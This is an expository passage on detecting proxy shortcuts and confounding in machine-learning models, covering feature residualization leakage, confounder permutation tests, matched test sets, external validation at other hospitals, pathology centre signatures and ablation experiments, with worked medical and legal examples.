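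Hamdan and colleagues repeated the test, again with the target as the proxy, on ten public datasets. Adjustment improved decision trees on eight datasets, random forests (which average many trees) and neural networks on seven each, and a nonlinear support vector machine on five. They found no leakage with linear models. With simulated proxies whose correlation with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, random forests showed signs of leakage on five of the ten datasets. In further simulations, leakage increased with the number of features.

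They also found it in a realistic medical task, diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. A random forest had an AUC of 0.71. This rose to 0.86 after adjustment for age, sex, education and depression score, and to 0.91 after adjustment for depression score alone. With shuffled features and the same depression adjustment, the AUC was still 0.84. Depression score and diagnosis were strongly correlated in this sample (0.61), so a clinic using such a model might diagnose people with ADHD because they were depressed.

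A rise in performance after adjustment is therefore a warning sign, though removing noise can also uncover a real signal. Hamdan and colleagues recommend shuffling the features, adjusting them and retraining. If the model still beats chance, the adjustment is leaking information into the features.

But a procedure that passes the shuffling check may still leak. In a simulation with the two-peaked distribution, adjustment raised R², the share of the target's variance that the model explains, from 0.29 to 0.42, although the feature and target were related only through the proxy. With shuffled features, R² stayed near zero because shuffling also broke the link between the proxy and the shape of the feature's distribution. Shuffling within each proxy group preserved that link and revealed the leak. Shuffling within groups is hard with several proxies or with a continuous one such as age, and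 Hamdan and colleagues know of no check that can rule out leakage. A direct supplementary check would be to train the same kind of model to predict the proxy from the adjusted features.

In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) describe how leakage nearly misled them. They recorded 231 healthy people speaking, extracted 264 features such as pitch and loudness, and tried to predict 66 scores from tests of planning, attention and similar abilities. They adjusted the features for sex, age and education, and trained random forests. They could predict only two of the scores reasonably well, both of them completion times on the Trail Making Test, which measures mental flexibility.

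The result seemed believable. Earlier studies of patients had linked speech melody to such abilities, and Kuhles and colleagues described an explanation they could have published, that both tasks draw on attention, working memory and overlapping brain regions. But the predictions were worse without the adjustment, when the model should have had more information. With the adjustment, R² was 0.26 for one of the two times, but the same procedure did at least as well in a fifth of 1,000 runs with shuffled features. For the other time, R² was 0.21 and only 1.7% of the shuffled runs matched it, so the speech features may have contributed something. When the team used a random forest instead of a linear regression for the adjustment, the first R² fell to 0.06 and the second fell below zero. They concluded that information about sex, age and education had leaked into the predictions.

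Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted income from social characteristics and mental health, without brain data, and treated educational qualifications as the proxy. Adjusting for qualifications made the predictions slightly more accurate. They think that here, too, the adjustment may have added information about qualifications.

### The full and partial confounder tests

Spisak's permutation tests avoid leakage because they don't alter the features or retrain the model. They need only the target, the predictions and the proxy for each case. The *full confounder test* checks the proxy-only null, and the *partial confounder test* checks the proxy-free null.

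To illustrate the idea behind the full test with the 1,000 radiographs, we shuffle the diagnoses among the portable images and, separately, among the fixed-scanner images. This preserves each scanner's share of disease but removes any other link between diagnosis and prediction. The lesion-reader's predictions have an R² of 0.36 with the real diagnoses and about 0.05 with the shuffled ones, so it must use more than the scanner. The scanner-reader's R² is also 0.36 with the real diagnoses, but it stays at 0.36 after every shuffle because the number of diseased portable images doesn't change.

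This simple shuffle doesn't work for a proxy such as age in days, because hardly any two people share a value. Spisak's algorithm, which builds on earlier work by Berrett and colleagues, therefore uses a looser shuffle:

1. Estimate how the target depends on the proxy, written q(y | c). For a numerical target, this is a smooth curve with normally distributed scatter around it. For a categorical one, it is a logistic regression.
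2. Pair the cases at random. For each pair i and j, decide by a weighted coin toss whether to swap their target values, with odds of q(y_j | c_i) · q(y_i | c_j) to q(y_i | c_i) · q(y_j | c_j). Repeat with new pairs, for 50 rounds by default.
3. Calculate R² between the model's original predictions and the shuffled targets.
4. Make 1,000 such shuffled copies. The p-value is the share of copies whose R² is at least as high as the real one.

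If memory declines with age, the shuffle will often swap the memory scores of two people aged 40 and 41, but it will rarely swap a 25-year-old's high score with an 80-year-old's low one. The shuffled scores therefore decline with age as the real ones do. If the model's predictions fit the real scores clearly better than the shuffled ones, the model captures something that age doesn't explain.

In the partial test, the target and the proxy swap roles. The algorithm shuffles the proxy while preserving its dependence on the target, and compares the shuffled proxy with the predictions. A small p-value means the predictions are more closely related to the proxy than the target alone can explain.

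Neither test assumes anything about how the predictions are distributed. This is an advantage over partial correlation, which, even in its rank-based version, gave too many false alarms in Spisak's simulations when relationships were slightly curved or distributions slightly irregular. But both tests depend on a good estimate of q. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Shah and Peters proved that no test of conditional independence can both control false alarms and detect real effects for every possible distribution. In the simulations, the partial test was reliable except when distributions were extremely irregular. With 1,000 cases, it found a bias that made up about 4% of the variance in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 cases, the bias had to make up about 12% of the variance for the test to find it at least three quarters of the time.

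The tests share the weakness of partial correlation when the proxy is badly recorded. In the heart-disease example, the predictions are related to severity among people with the same recorded body-mass index, so the full test would reject the proxy-only null given enough patients. That rejection would be correct for recorded body-mass index, but it would wrongly suggest that the model relies on more than body fat.

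The partial test can also check whether an adjustment has worked. Spisak applied it to models that diagnose autism from the brain scans of 866 people at several imaging centres. The unadjusted model was biased by centre. The test still detected bias (p = 0.009) after adjustment with ComBat, a popular method for making data from different sites comparable, but detected none after ordinary feature regression.

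Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026) used both tests in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* They tried to predict seven self-reported traits, such as insomnia, napping and snoring, from brain scans of 28,088 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. To make the task easier, they compared people who gave opposite answers. The best models still performed poorly. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) were between 0.50 and 0.59, and guessing would give 0.50.

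Brain scans contain a lot of information about age and sex, and many of the sleep traits vary with both. For every trait, the full test rejected the hypothesis that age and sex explained everything (p ≤ 0.001). The partial test showed that age and sex influenced the best models for every trait except whether someone was a morning or evening person.

Raimondo and colleagues also trained baseline models on age and sex alone, and for most traits these did about as well as the models that used scans. The baseline models did better for napping and ease of getting up, and worse for sleep duration. The full test alone would suggest that the scans contain information about sleep beyond age and sex. With thousands of people per trait, however, even a tiny association can produce a very small p-value, and so can a slightly wrong estimate of how a trait depends on age. The comparison with the baseline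 was therefore needed to show how little the test's rejection meant. Any extra information might also concern something else that shows in the brain, such as general health. Raimondo and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that brain scans predict sleep traits independently of age and sex.

### Testing where the proxy doesn't help

Chyzhyk and colleagues propose leaving the data unadjusted and choosing a set of test cases in which the proxy and the target are unrelated. A model that relies only on the proxy will then do no better than chance. They call this form of matching *confound-isolating cross-validation*.

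The algorithm starts with everyone in the dataset and repeatedly removes four people at random. It is more likely to remove people whose combination of target and proxy is more common than it would be if the two were independent. For instance, if older people tend to score lower on a reasoning test, the algorithm tends to remove old people with low scores and young people with high ones. It stops when a fifth of the people remain. They become the test set, everyone else becomes the training set, and the process repeats with different random choices.

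In Cam-CAN, a British study of people aged 18 to 88, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) had a correlation of −0.67 with age. After half the people had been removed, the correlation was −0.17, and in the final test set it was close to zero. Chyzhyk and colleagues then compared this method with residualization fitted on training data and with models that used only the proxy. The table gives the average prediction error, followed by the chance-level error, measured by shuffling the target.

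| Prediction from brain scans (proxy) | No adjustment | Residualized features | Confound-isolating test set | Proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Cam-CAN (head motion) | 6.17 / 16.00 | 9.30 / 15.79 | 6.49 / 15.21 | 13.74 / 15.22 |
| Fluid intelligence, Cam-CAN (age) | 4.10 / 6.05 | 5.59 / 6.04 | 4.31 / 4.60 | 4.03 / 5.70 |
| Age, UK Biobank (head motion) | 4.82 / 6.95 | 8.23 / 7.12 | 5.08 / 7.26 | 6.24 / 6.29 |

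Older people move more in the scanner, so a model that predicts age from brain activity might only be detecting movement. In the Cam-CAN data, all the methods suggest that the model detects more than movement. For fluid intelligence, a model given only a person's age did as well as one that used the scans, and neither residualization (p = 0.23) nor the confound-isolating test (p = 0.06) clearly beat chance. Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that age explains the whole prediction. The p-value of 0.06 makes that conclusion less certain, especially as each test set had only about 120 people.

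The methods gave different results on the UK Biobank. With residualized features, the model predicted age worse than chance, while on the confound-isolating test set it did nearly as well as without any adjustment. Chyzhyk and colleagues take the second result as correct and say that residualization removed variance shared by age and head motion. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Head motion alone barely predicted age in this sample, so a linear adjustment should have had little shared variance to remove.

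The method needs no model of how the proxy affects the features, so it can't leak the way residualization does, but it has other drawbacks. It puts the most balanced cases in the test set, which leaves the training set with a stronger link between proxy and target than the full data had. A model may therefore learn the shortcut more thoroughly, so a failure on the test set doesn't show that the inputs lack other information. If proxy and target are very closely related, the algorithm has so few suitable people to choose from that it may pick the same ones every time. The test set is also balanced only for the recorded values of the proxy.

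### When adjustment removes too much

An adjustment can also remove genuine signal. Suppose that disease makes a spot on a radiograph 10 units brighter, from 100 to 110, and that the scanner has no effect. Because 80% of the portable images and 20% of the fixed ones show disease, the average brightness is 108 on the portable scanner and 102 on the fixed one. Residualization attributes this difference to the scanner and subtracts it. Afterwards, diseased images are on average only 6.4 units brighter than healthy ones, a loss of more than a third of the genuine signal.

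Chaibub Neto (2020) derives the general rule in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*. In a linear model with one proxy, residualization multiplies a feature's genuine covariance with the target by 1 − r(c,y)², where r(c,y) is the correlation between the proxy and the target. In the scanner example, r(c,y) is 0.6, so 64% of the genuine covariance remains. If the correlation were 0.9, 19% would remain.

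Chaibub Neto's alternative is to regress each feature on both the proxy and the target in the training data, then subtract only the proxy's contribution. In the brightness example, the scanner's estimated contribution would be zero, so the images would not change. Adjusting a test case requires its recorded proxy but not its target, because the coefficients come from the training data. The method is designed for linear models and for cases where the target affects the features, as a disease affects an image.

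Spisak's results also show signs of over-adjustment. In the autism study, the partial test gave a p-value of 1.0 after feature regression, which means that every shuffled copy of the imaging centre variable was at least as closely related to the predictions as the real one was. Diagnosis varied somewhat by centre, so an unbiased model's predictions should have varied by centre too. The regression seems to have made the relationship between predictions and centre weaker than the differences in diagnosis would produce.

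Whether such a loss matters depends on where people will use the model. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, call a variable a confound only if its association with the target differs between the sample and the population of interest. If women score higher than men on some clinical scale in both, adjusting for sex discards useful information. They also trained models on biased samples of brain scans and tested them on unbiased ones, where adjustment should have helped. Neither adjusting the images nor the other methods they tried predicted more accurately than ignoring the confound.

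Adjusting for every recorded variable isn't safe either. In simulations with random forests, Sinha and Raamana (2025) found that adjusting for the wrong variables could increase bias, and so, sometimes, could adjusting for a true confounder (*Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*). They recommend measuring the bias that remains after each set of adjustments instead of choosing variables one at a time.

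Spangher and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on people's choices learns something about good writing that no list of explicit criteria captures. Because the model might instead pick up on irrelevant features of the texts, they searched for suspect variables, split the data by the most common ones, deleted those that were easy to remove, such as signatures and links, and residualized the models' scores on the rest. They treat the adjusted figures as lower bounds to allow for over-adjustment.

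For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the trained model predicted which ones readers would upvote with an AUC of 0.79. Adjusting for about 70 suspect variables lowered this by roughly 0.05, and the researchers estimated that adjusting for more would bring it no lower than 0.73. A model restricted to explicit criteria levelled off at about 0.67. Some of the suspect variables probably overlap with quality. A first-person narrator, for example, may be common in horror stories, which attract more votes, but may also make a story better. Adjusting for such variables also removes some of what the trained model legitimately learned, so any lead that remains is more convincing. The adjusted figure is a lower bound only if the list of suspect variables is nearly complete and the measurements are accurate, because a missed variable would bias it upwards.

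Sometimes the proxy overlaps almost completely with the quality being measured, as in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging AI-generated texts. In its original data, the longer text was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, so subtracting the effect of length would have removed nearly all the differences in quality. The researchers had texts rewritten to reverse which one was longer, but they still could not separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. The longer texts may have contained more useful analysis, and the rewriting may have changed more than the length.

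## Matched test sets and data from new places

In a *matched test set*, the proxy is equally common among positives and negatives. Chyzhyk and colleagues' algorithm selects such sets, but medical researchers more often build them by pairing each patient with a similar person who doesn't have the disease, as epidemiologists do in case-control studies.

### Building a matched test set

The procedure has five steps:

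1. List the variables that the model might detect instead of the intended feature, and record them for every test case.
2. For each positive case, select the most similar negative case. If there are many variables, a measure such as Gower's dissimilarity can combine them by putting each difference on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging.
3. Check that the variables no longer predict the target in the selected set.
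4. Run the model on this set without retraining it, and also on a random selection of about the same size.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for the AUC, because matched sets are often small.

For the third step, researchers often test each variable for a significant association with the target. In a small set, these tests can miss imbalances that a model could use. It is also useful to run a proxy-only baseline on the matched set and confirm that its AUC is close to 0.5.

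In the scanner example, pairing diseased and healthy images from the same scanner gives 100 pairs per scanner, because there are only 100 healthy images from the portable scanner and 100 diseased images from the fixed one. The matched set has 400 images and leaves 600 unused.

A tester can also reverse the association. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained language models to recognise dementia from speech transcripts, with the speaker's gender as the proxy. They drew training sets in which dementia was more common in one gender, and test sets in which it was more common, by the same factor, in the other. The table applies both methods to the scanner example.

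| What the model uses | AUC, original data | AUC, matched | AUC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lesion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scanner and lesion | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Chest tube | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model that relies on chest tubes passes both tests because nobody matched the images on tubes. The model that uses both scanner and lesion does worse than one might expect, given that it still detects lesions with an AUC of 0.80 among images from the same scanner. The point it adds for a portable scanner is only noise in the matched set, and in the reversed set that point is misleading so often that the model appears to perform no better than chance. Comparing each diseased image only with healthy images from the same scanner avoids this problem.

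Bender and colleagues found a way to avoid drawing a new test set for every strength of association. From a model's results on their balanced test set, they calculated how it would perform at any correlation φ between machine and health. For example, the share of patients that the model catches is

TPR(φ) = (1 + φ)/2 · TPR₁ + (1 − φ)/2 · TPR₂,

where TPR₁ and TPR₂ are the shares it catches on each machine. The scanner-reader catches every patient on the portable scanner and none on the fixed one. The formula gives 80% for the original correlation of 0.6, 50% for no correlation and 20% for −0.6. For a model that catches the same share on both machines, the figure never changes.

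Pairs can also be alike in everything except the proxy. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that mark where a surgeon removing a gallbladder can safely cut. Surgeons mostly hold their instruments in the safe zone, so a network might just mark the area around the instruments. From each of 23 short video clips in which little else moved, the team chose 50 pairs of frames between which the instruments moved far but the background barely changed. A network that ignored the instruments would mark the same zones in both frames, but the networks' markings shifted. This method needs no correct answers, but it tests whether a model uses the proxy, not whether it uses anything else.

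### The hip-fracture study

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and tested it on another 5,970, of which 207 showed a fracture. They also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body-mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 details of how the hospital handled the X-ray, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and whether the order was marked priority.

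Separate models predicted all 19 of these variables from the image better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner and 0.79 for priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture. A baseline that used only the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

The team then built matched test sets, using Gower's dissimilarity to find the closest available control for each fracture image.

| Test set | Images | Patients | AUC for fracture |
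|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 5,970 | 2,256 | 0.78 |
| Random controls | 416 | 275 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 252 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 217 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 186 | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. All five sets contain the same 207 fracture images, and the model's scores for them are the same in every set. The AUC must therefore have fallen because the model gave the matched controls higher scores than it gave other people without fractures. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures indirectly, through the patient and hospital variables.

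The team would have missed the problem if they had matched only on age and sex, as researchers commonly do. The table doesn't cleanly separate patient variables from hospital ones. Matching on pain and falls happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two main scanners, so part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanner.

The hospital variables alone had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image to them did not improve the prediction. Another result seems to contradict the conclusion, because it suggests that the image added something. A model that combined the image with the patient and hospital variables had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the same variables without the image. But the 0.87 baseline was not making the best use of its inputs, since the hospital variables did better on their own.

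The team repeated the test on a model that William Gale and colleagues built at the University of Adelaide in 2017. Gale and one of his co-authors also worked on the Mount Sinai study. The Adelaide model's AUC was 0.99 with random controls and 0.99 in the fully matched set (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.0).

The Adelaide model passed this test, so it did not rely only on the matched variables, but there were fewer of these than at Mount Sinai. An unrecorded proxy could still explain the result, but to give an AUC of 0.99 by itself, a yes-or-no feature would have to be present in about 99% of the fracture images and absent from about 99% of the others. All the hospital variables at Mount Sinai together reached only 0.89. The remaining candidates are things that accompany nearly every broken hip, such as the angle at which patients hold the injured leg.

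The two models differed in several ways that might explain the results. The Adelaide team trained theirs on about twice as many images, 12% of which showed fractures, compared with 3% at Mount Sinai. The Adelaide team also checked some of the labels by hand. One network in their model cropped each image to the hip joint, and another analyzed the crop at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model used whole X-rays shrunk to 299 × 299.

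The Mount Sinai model also had little chance of learning what a fracture looks like. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to compare many models quickly, so they used a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced its output to ten numbers per X-ray. The fracture model received only these ten numbers, and the scanner predicted eight of them better than any other recorded variable did. The study shows how completely a model can depend on proxies and still achieve a respectable AUC, but it doesn't show that networks in general fail to detect fractures.

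### Other reasons for a drop

A drop after matching doesn't always mean that the model relied on the matched variables. People who resemble hip-fracture patients in every recorded respect may have thin bones, worn joints or old injuries that make their X-rays harder to read. Even a model that looked only for fractures would then do worse on the matched set. Having radiologists read the same images would help settle this. If they can still find the fractures, the model is missing visible evidence. Harder images could plausibly explain a drop from 0.78 to 0.67, but for them to explain a drop to 0.52, the fractures would have to be nearly invisible.

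Some images labelled as having a fracture may not have shown one, because the team used software to extract the labels from radiologists' reports, which covered several images per patient. But this was equally true of the set with random controls, where the AUC was 0.77.

The model may also have detected fractures weakly, with the proxies' effect on its scores hiding the signal. Badgeley and colleagues compared all the fracture images with all the controls, not each fracture image with its own control. Suppose a model's AUC is 0.60 among people with the same values of the matched variables, and those variables account for three quarters of the variation in its scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC for the whole matched set is only about 0.55, which is within the reported interval.

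That interval is probably too narrow as well, because the 411 images came from 186 patients and images of the same person tend to resemble each other. If each patient counted once, the interval would be roughly 0.44 to 0.60. The matched test set's small size doesn't explain the drop, though, since the random set was just as small.

The matched set is also unusual. The average age was 74, compared with 61 for all the test images, and the images came from only six of the 11 scanners. The AUC of 0.52 is evidence about what the model uses, but it doesn't predict how well the model would work in any clinic.

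Errors in the records can leave matched pairs less alike than they seem, and the remaining differences help a model that relies on proxies. Badgeley and colleagues had to fill in many missing values, so their pairs probably had this problem. The Mount Sinai model failed anyway, so poor matching doesn't explain its failure, but it could help explain why another model passes.

Matching can even remove the target itself. *Uncontrolled eating and sensation-seeking partially explain the prediction of future binge drinking* (Rane, Musial and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans taken at age 14 to predict who would be a heavy binge drinker at 22. The researchers drew people at random with replacement until a given variable was equally common in both groups, rather than pairing them. They did this for 113 variables and confirmed the most striking results on 78 people they had set aside.

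Accuracy for these 78 people was about 74%. It fell by about 14 percentage points after balancing for either sensation-seeking at age 14 or uncontrolled eating at 22. The researchers take the results as a sign that binge drinking and binge eating share early traces in the brain, which are associated with sensation-seeking. They don't regard either variable as a fault in the model.

Accuracy also fell by 14 points after balancing for alcohol consumption in the past month at age 22. Rane and colleagues had included alcohol variables to check that the method worked. But recent drinking is close to being the target, so even a model that detected what it should would fail this test. The drop shows that the predictions are related to the matched variable, but researchers have to decide on other grounds whether that variable is a proxy.

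The 14-point drop for sensation-seeking is also surprisingly large. Of the 39 binge drinkers, 24 scored above average, as did 18 of the 39 others. Rebalancing the test cases could lower an unchanged model's accuracy by at most about 8 points, because this imbalance is so small. The rest of the drop must have another cause, perhaps retraining the model on resampled people. Keeping the model unchanged avoids this ambiguity.

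### Testing at another hospital

Unlike matching, testing a model on data from a new place does not require a record of the proxy, so it can reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought of, provided that the proxy and the target are related differently there.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) described the pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals by a metal token in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's network. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, versus about 1% at each of the other two. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

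The network did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on, where its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. This suggests that the apparent drop in performance wasn't a failure to transfer. The AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined images was inflated because, in nearly three quarters of the comparisons behind it, the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other image from NIH. Just ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two places.

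To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of the same size and overall pneumonia rate that differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
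| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more useful the hospital was as a proxy, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, all four networks trained on unequal pneumonia rates did worse than the one trained on equal rates. This suggests the shortcut also left them less able to recognise pneumonia itself. The Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence interval for the lowest AUC runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

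Using a single hospital doesn't solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted.

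Performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts. The patients may be less ill, or the hospital may define the disease differently. At Mount Sinai, for instance, an X-ray was labeled positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Performance can even improve at a new hospital if its labels are more accurate.

### Hospital signatures in pathology

Much larger models and datasets have not removed these signatures. Pathology foundation models are networks pretrained on large collections of microscope images of tissue. They convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for diagnosis. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and the embeddings reflect these differences.

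Ten such models were compared by de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated a *robustness index*:

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre,

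with both counts summed over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. At the other extreme was Phikon-v2, with 0.74. From its embeddings, a simple classifier could identify the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

Readers need to see the accuracy for cancer type alongside the index, because the index doesn't measure how much biology a model captures. In this dataset, two random patches are as likely to share a cancer type as to share a centre, so meaningless embeddings would score about 1, higher than most of the real models.

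A centre's signature in the embeddings doesn't prove that a diagnosis depends on it. De Jong and colleagues therefore also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of the neighbours that had the wrongly predicted type would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did.

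In a larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on tissue from 34 centres and found similar weaknesses in all of them. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the centre could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier called a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

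*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports that Kömen and colleagues standardised the stain colours and corrected the embeddings but could not eliminate the drops in performance between centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reported that further training raised a newer version of the index for every model tested, often to about 0.9. Average accuracy on the biological classes changed by no more than half a percentage point, so the models seem to have lost little useful information.

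These signatures also affect how researchers should divide their data. If images from one hospital appear in both the training and the test set, a model can benefit from recognising the hospital. *From Counting Cells to Reconstructing Death*, a commentary on forensic pathology, cites a comparison across 58 tasks in which keeping each hospital's images in a single set lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069.

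A signature can also change over time. Bender and colleagues point out that a photoacoustic machine's sensors wear out and its software gets updated. Even with only one machine, a network could use the machine's state as a proxy if a study scans all its patients first and its healthy volunteers later.

### When the proxy holds everywhere

Testing a model on data from new places exposes a proxy only if its relationship with the target varies from place to place. Zech and colleagues noted that some of these relationships don't vary. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model that relies on seeing the tube might do well at every hospital. It would still miss patients who had just arrived in the emergency department and didn't yet have a tube.

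Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, turn this into a general argument. Their example is how staff position a patient for an X-ray, which, in an earlier study of COVID-19 detectors, was related to the diagnosis in both of the datasets used. Suppose that in every population researchers can test, sick people lie in one position and healthy people in another. One model detects the disease and another detects the position. The argument then runs as follows:

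1. A validation test compares a model's predictions with the true diagnoses, and its result depends on nothing else.
2. In every available population, disease and position go together, so the two models make identical predictions.
3. Identical predictions produce identical test results, so no such test can tell the models apart.

Adding another population helps only if position does not always match disease there, which would mean that the proxy does not hold everywhere. Otherwise, a model that relies on position and one that relies on disease will agree again.

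The conclusion follows, but the second step needs the strong assumption that position and disease coincide in every patient. It isn't enough for position to predict disease equally well everywhere. In the scanner example, the model that looks for lesions and the model that looks for chest tubes have the same AUC but make mistakes on different images. If tubes and visible lesions are unrelated among people of the same health status, the two models disagree on 32% of images. A researcher who had recorded the tubes could examine those images to see which feature the predictions followed.

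In medicine, a proxy probably rarely coincides exactly with the disease, so Oh and Jin's argument seldom applies in its strict form. The more common danger is an unrecorded proxy that predicts the disease about equally well at every hospital. The data then already contain the cases that would expose the model's reliance on the proxy, but nobody knows which ones they are, and summary figures such as the AUC don't reveal them.

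Researchers should therefore consider how hospitals use their scanners when choosing where to run external tests. Ten hospitals that all use portable scanners for their sickest patients provide little more evidence against a scanner shortcut than one does. A single hospital that uses portable scanners for routine check-ups would provide far more.

When disease and position always coincide in the data, there are no patients who are sick but lie as healthy people do. Such a patient could show whether the model relies on more than position, so Oh and Jin suggest two ways to produce the case deliberately. Researchers can add signs of the disease to an image of a healthy person without changing the position. Or they can find a place where disease and position are known not to be linked, such as a ward that images everyone in the same position. Both methods require knowledge from outside the model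 and its test results. To edit the image, researchers need to know what the disease looks like, and to choose the ward, they need to have thought of position as a possible proxy.

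## Changing the input or the training data

Adding signs of disease to a healthy person's X-ray, as Oh and Jin suggest, is one way to test a model by changing what it receives. A more common way is *ablation*, which means removing part of the input to see what changes. Researchers run three versions of this experiment, and each supports a different claim:

1. **Keep only the proxy.** This is the proxy-only baseline, which shows whether the proxy is sufficient for a good score.
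2. **Remove the proxy at test time.** They leave the trained model unchanged and delete the proxy from the test inputs. A drop in performance suggests that this particular model depends on the proxy.
3. **Remove the proxy before training.** They train a new model on inputs without the proxy, which shows whether a model can learn the task without it.

Suppose we could erase every trace of the scanner from the 1,000 radiographs, and a network trained on the edited images learned to detect lesions. The table gives the AUC for each experiment.

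| What the original model uses | Original images | New model, scanner only | Original model, scanner removed | New model, scanner removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lesion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scanner and lesion | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the second experiment tells the three models apart, because the other two, like residualizing the features, involve training a new model.

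The second experiment can understate a model's dependence. If the scanner leaves two traces, such as a label in the corner and a certain graininess, a model may do nearly as well with either one. Removing the label alone would then change little.

### Predicting tribunal rulings

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) ran all three experiments on rulings of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A useful forecast has to come before the ruling, but researchers can rarely get documents from that stage. They work instead from published judgments, whose wording may reveal who won.

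The team had 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Their models took a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts as input, and predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result. The team tested them on 1,128 claims whose outcomes a human expert had labelled.

The experiments used a simple model that assigns weights to 5,000 common three-word phrases. The team asked DeepSeek, a large language model, which phrases might reveal the outcome, and it picked 200, including "respondents failed to". The scores below are macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses for each outcome and averages the results across the three outcomes.

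| Experiment | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases, in training and testing | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 phrases | 56.07 |
| The 200 phrases removed at test time | 60.85 |
| The 200 phrases removed before training | 61.62 |

For comparison, predicting a loss every time would score about 22, and legal experts who saw the same summaries scored about 51.

The 200 phrases are nearly sufficient on their own, yet removing them lowers the trained model's performance by only 1.42 points, possibly because the other 4,800 phrases carry much of the same information. Retraining recovers about half of the loss, presumably because the new model can give more weight to the remaining phrases.

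The drop at test time is weak evidence for Watson and colleagues' conclusion that the model relies on the giveaway phrases. With 1,128 test claims, a single score has a margin of error of about three points. Comparing two scores on the same claims is more precise, but differences this small could still be due to chance.

They also conclude that models can extract a genuine legal signal once the giveaways are removed. That conclusion depends on how good the list of giveaways is. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is little better than random guessing.

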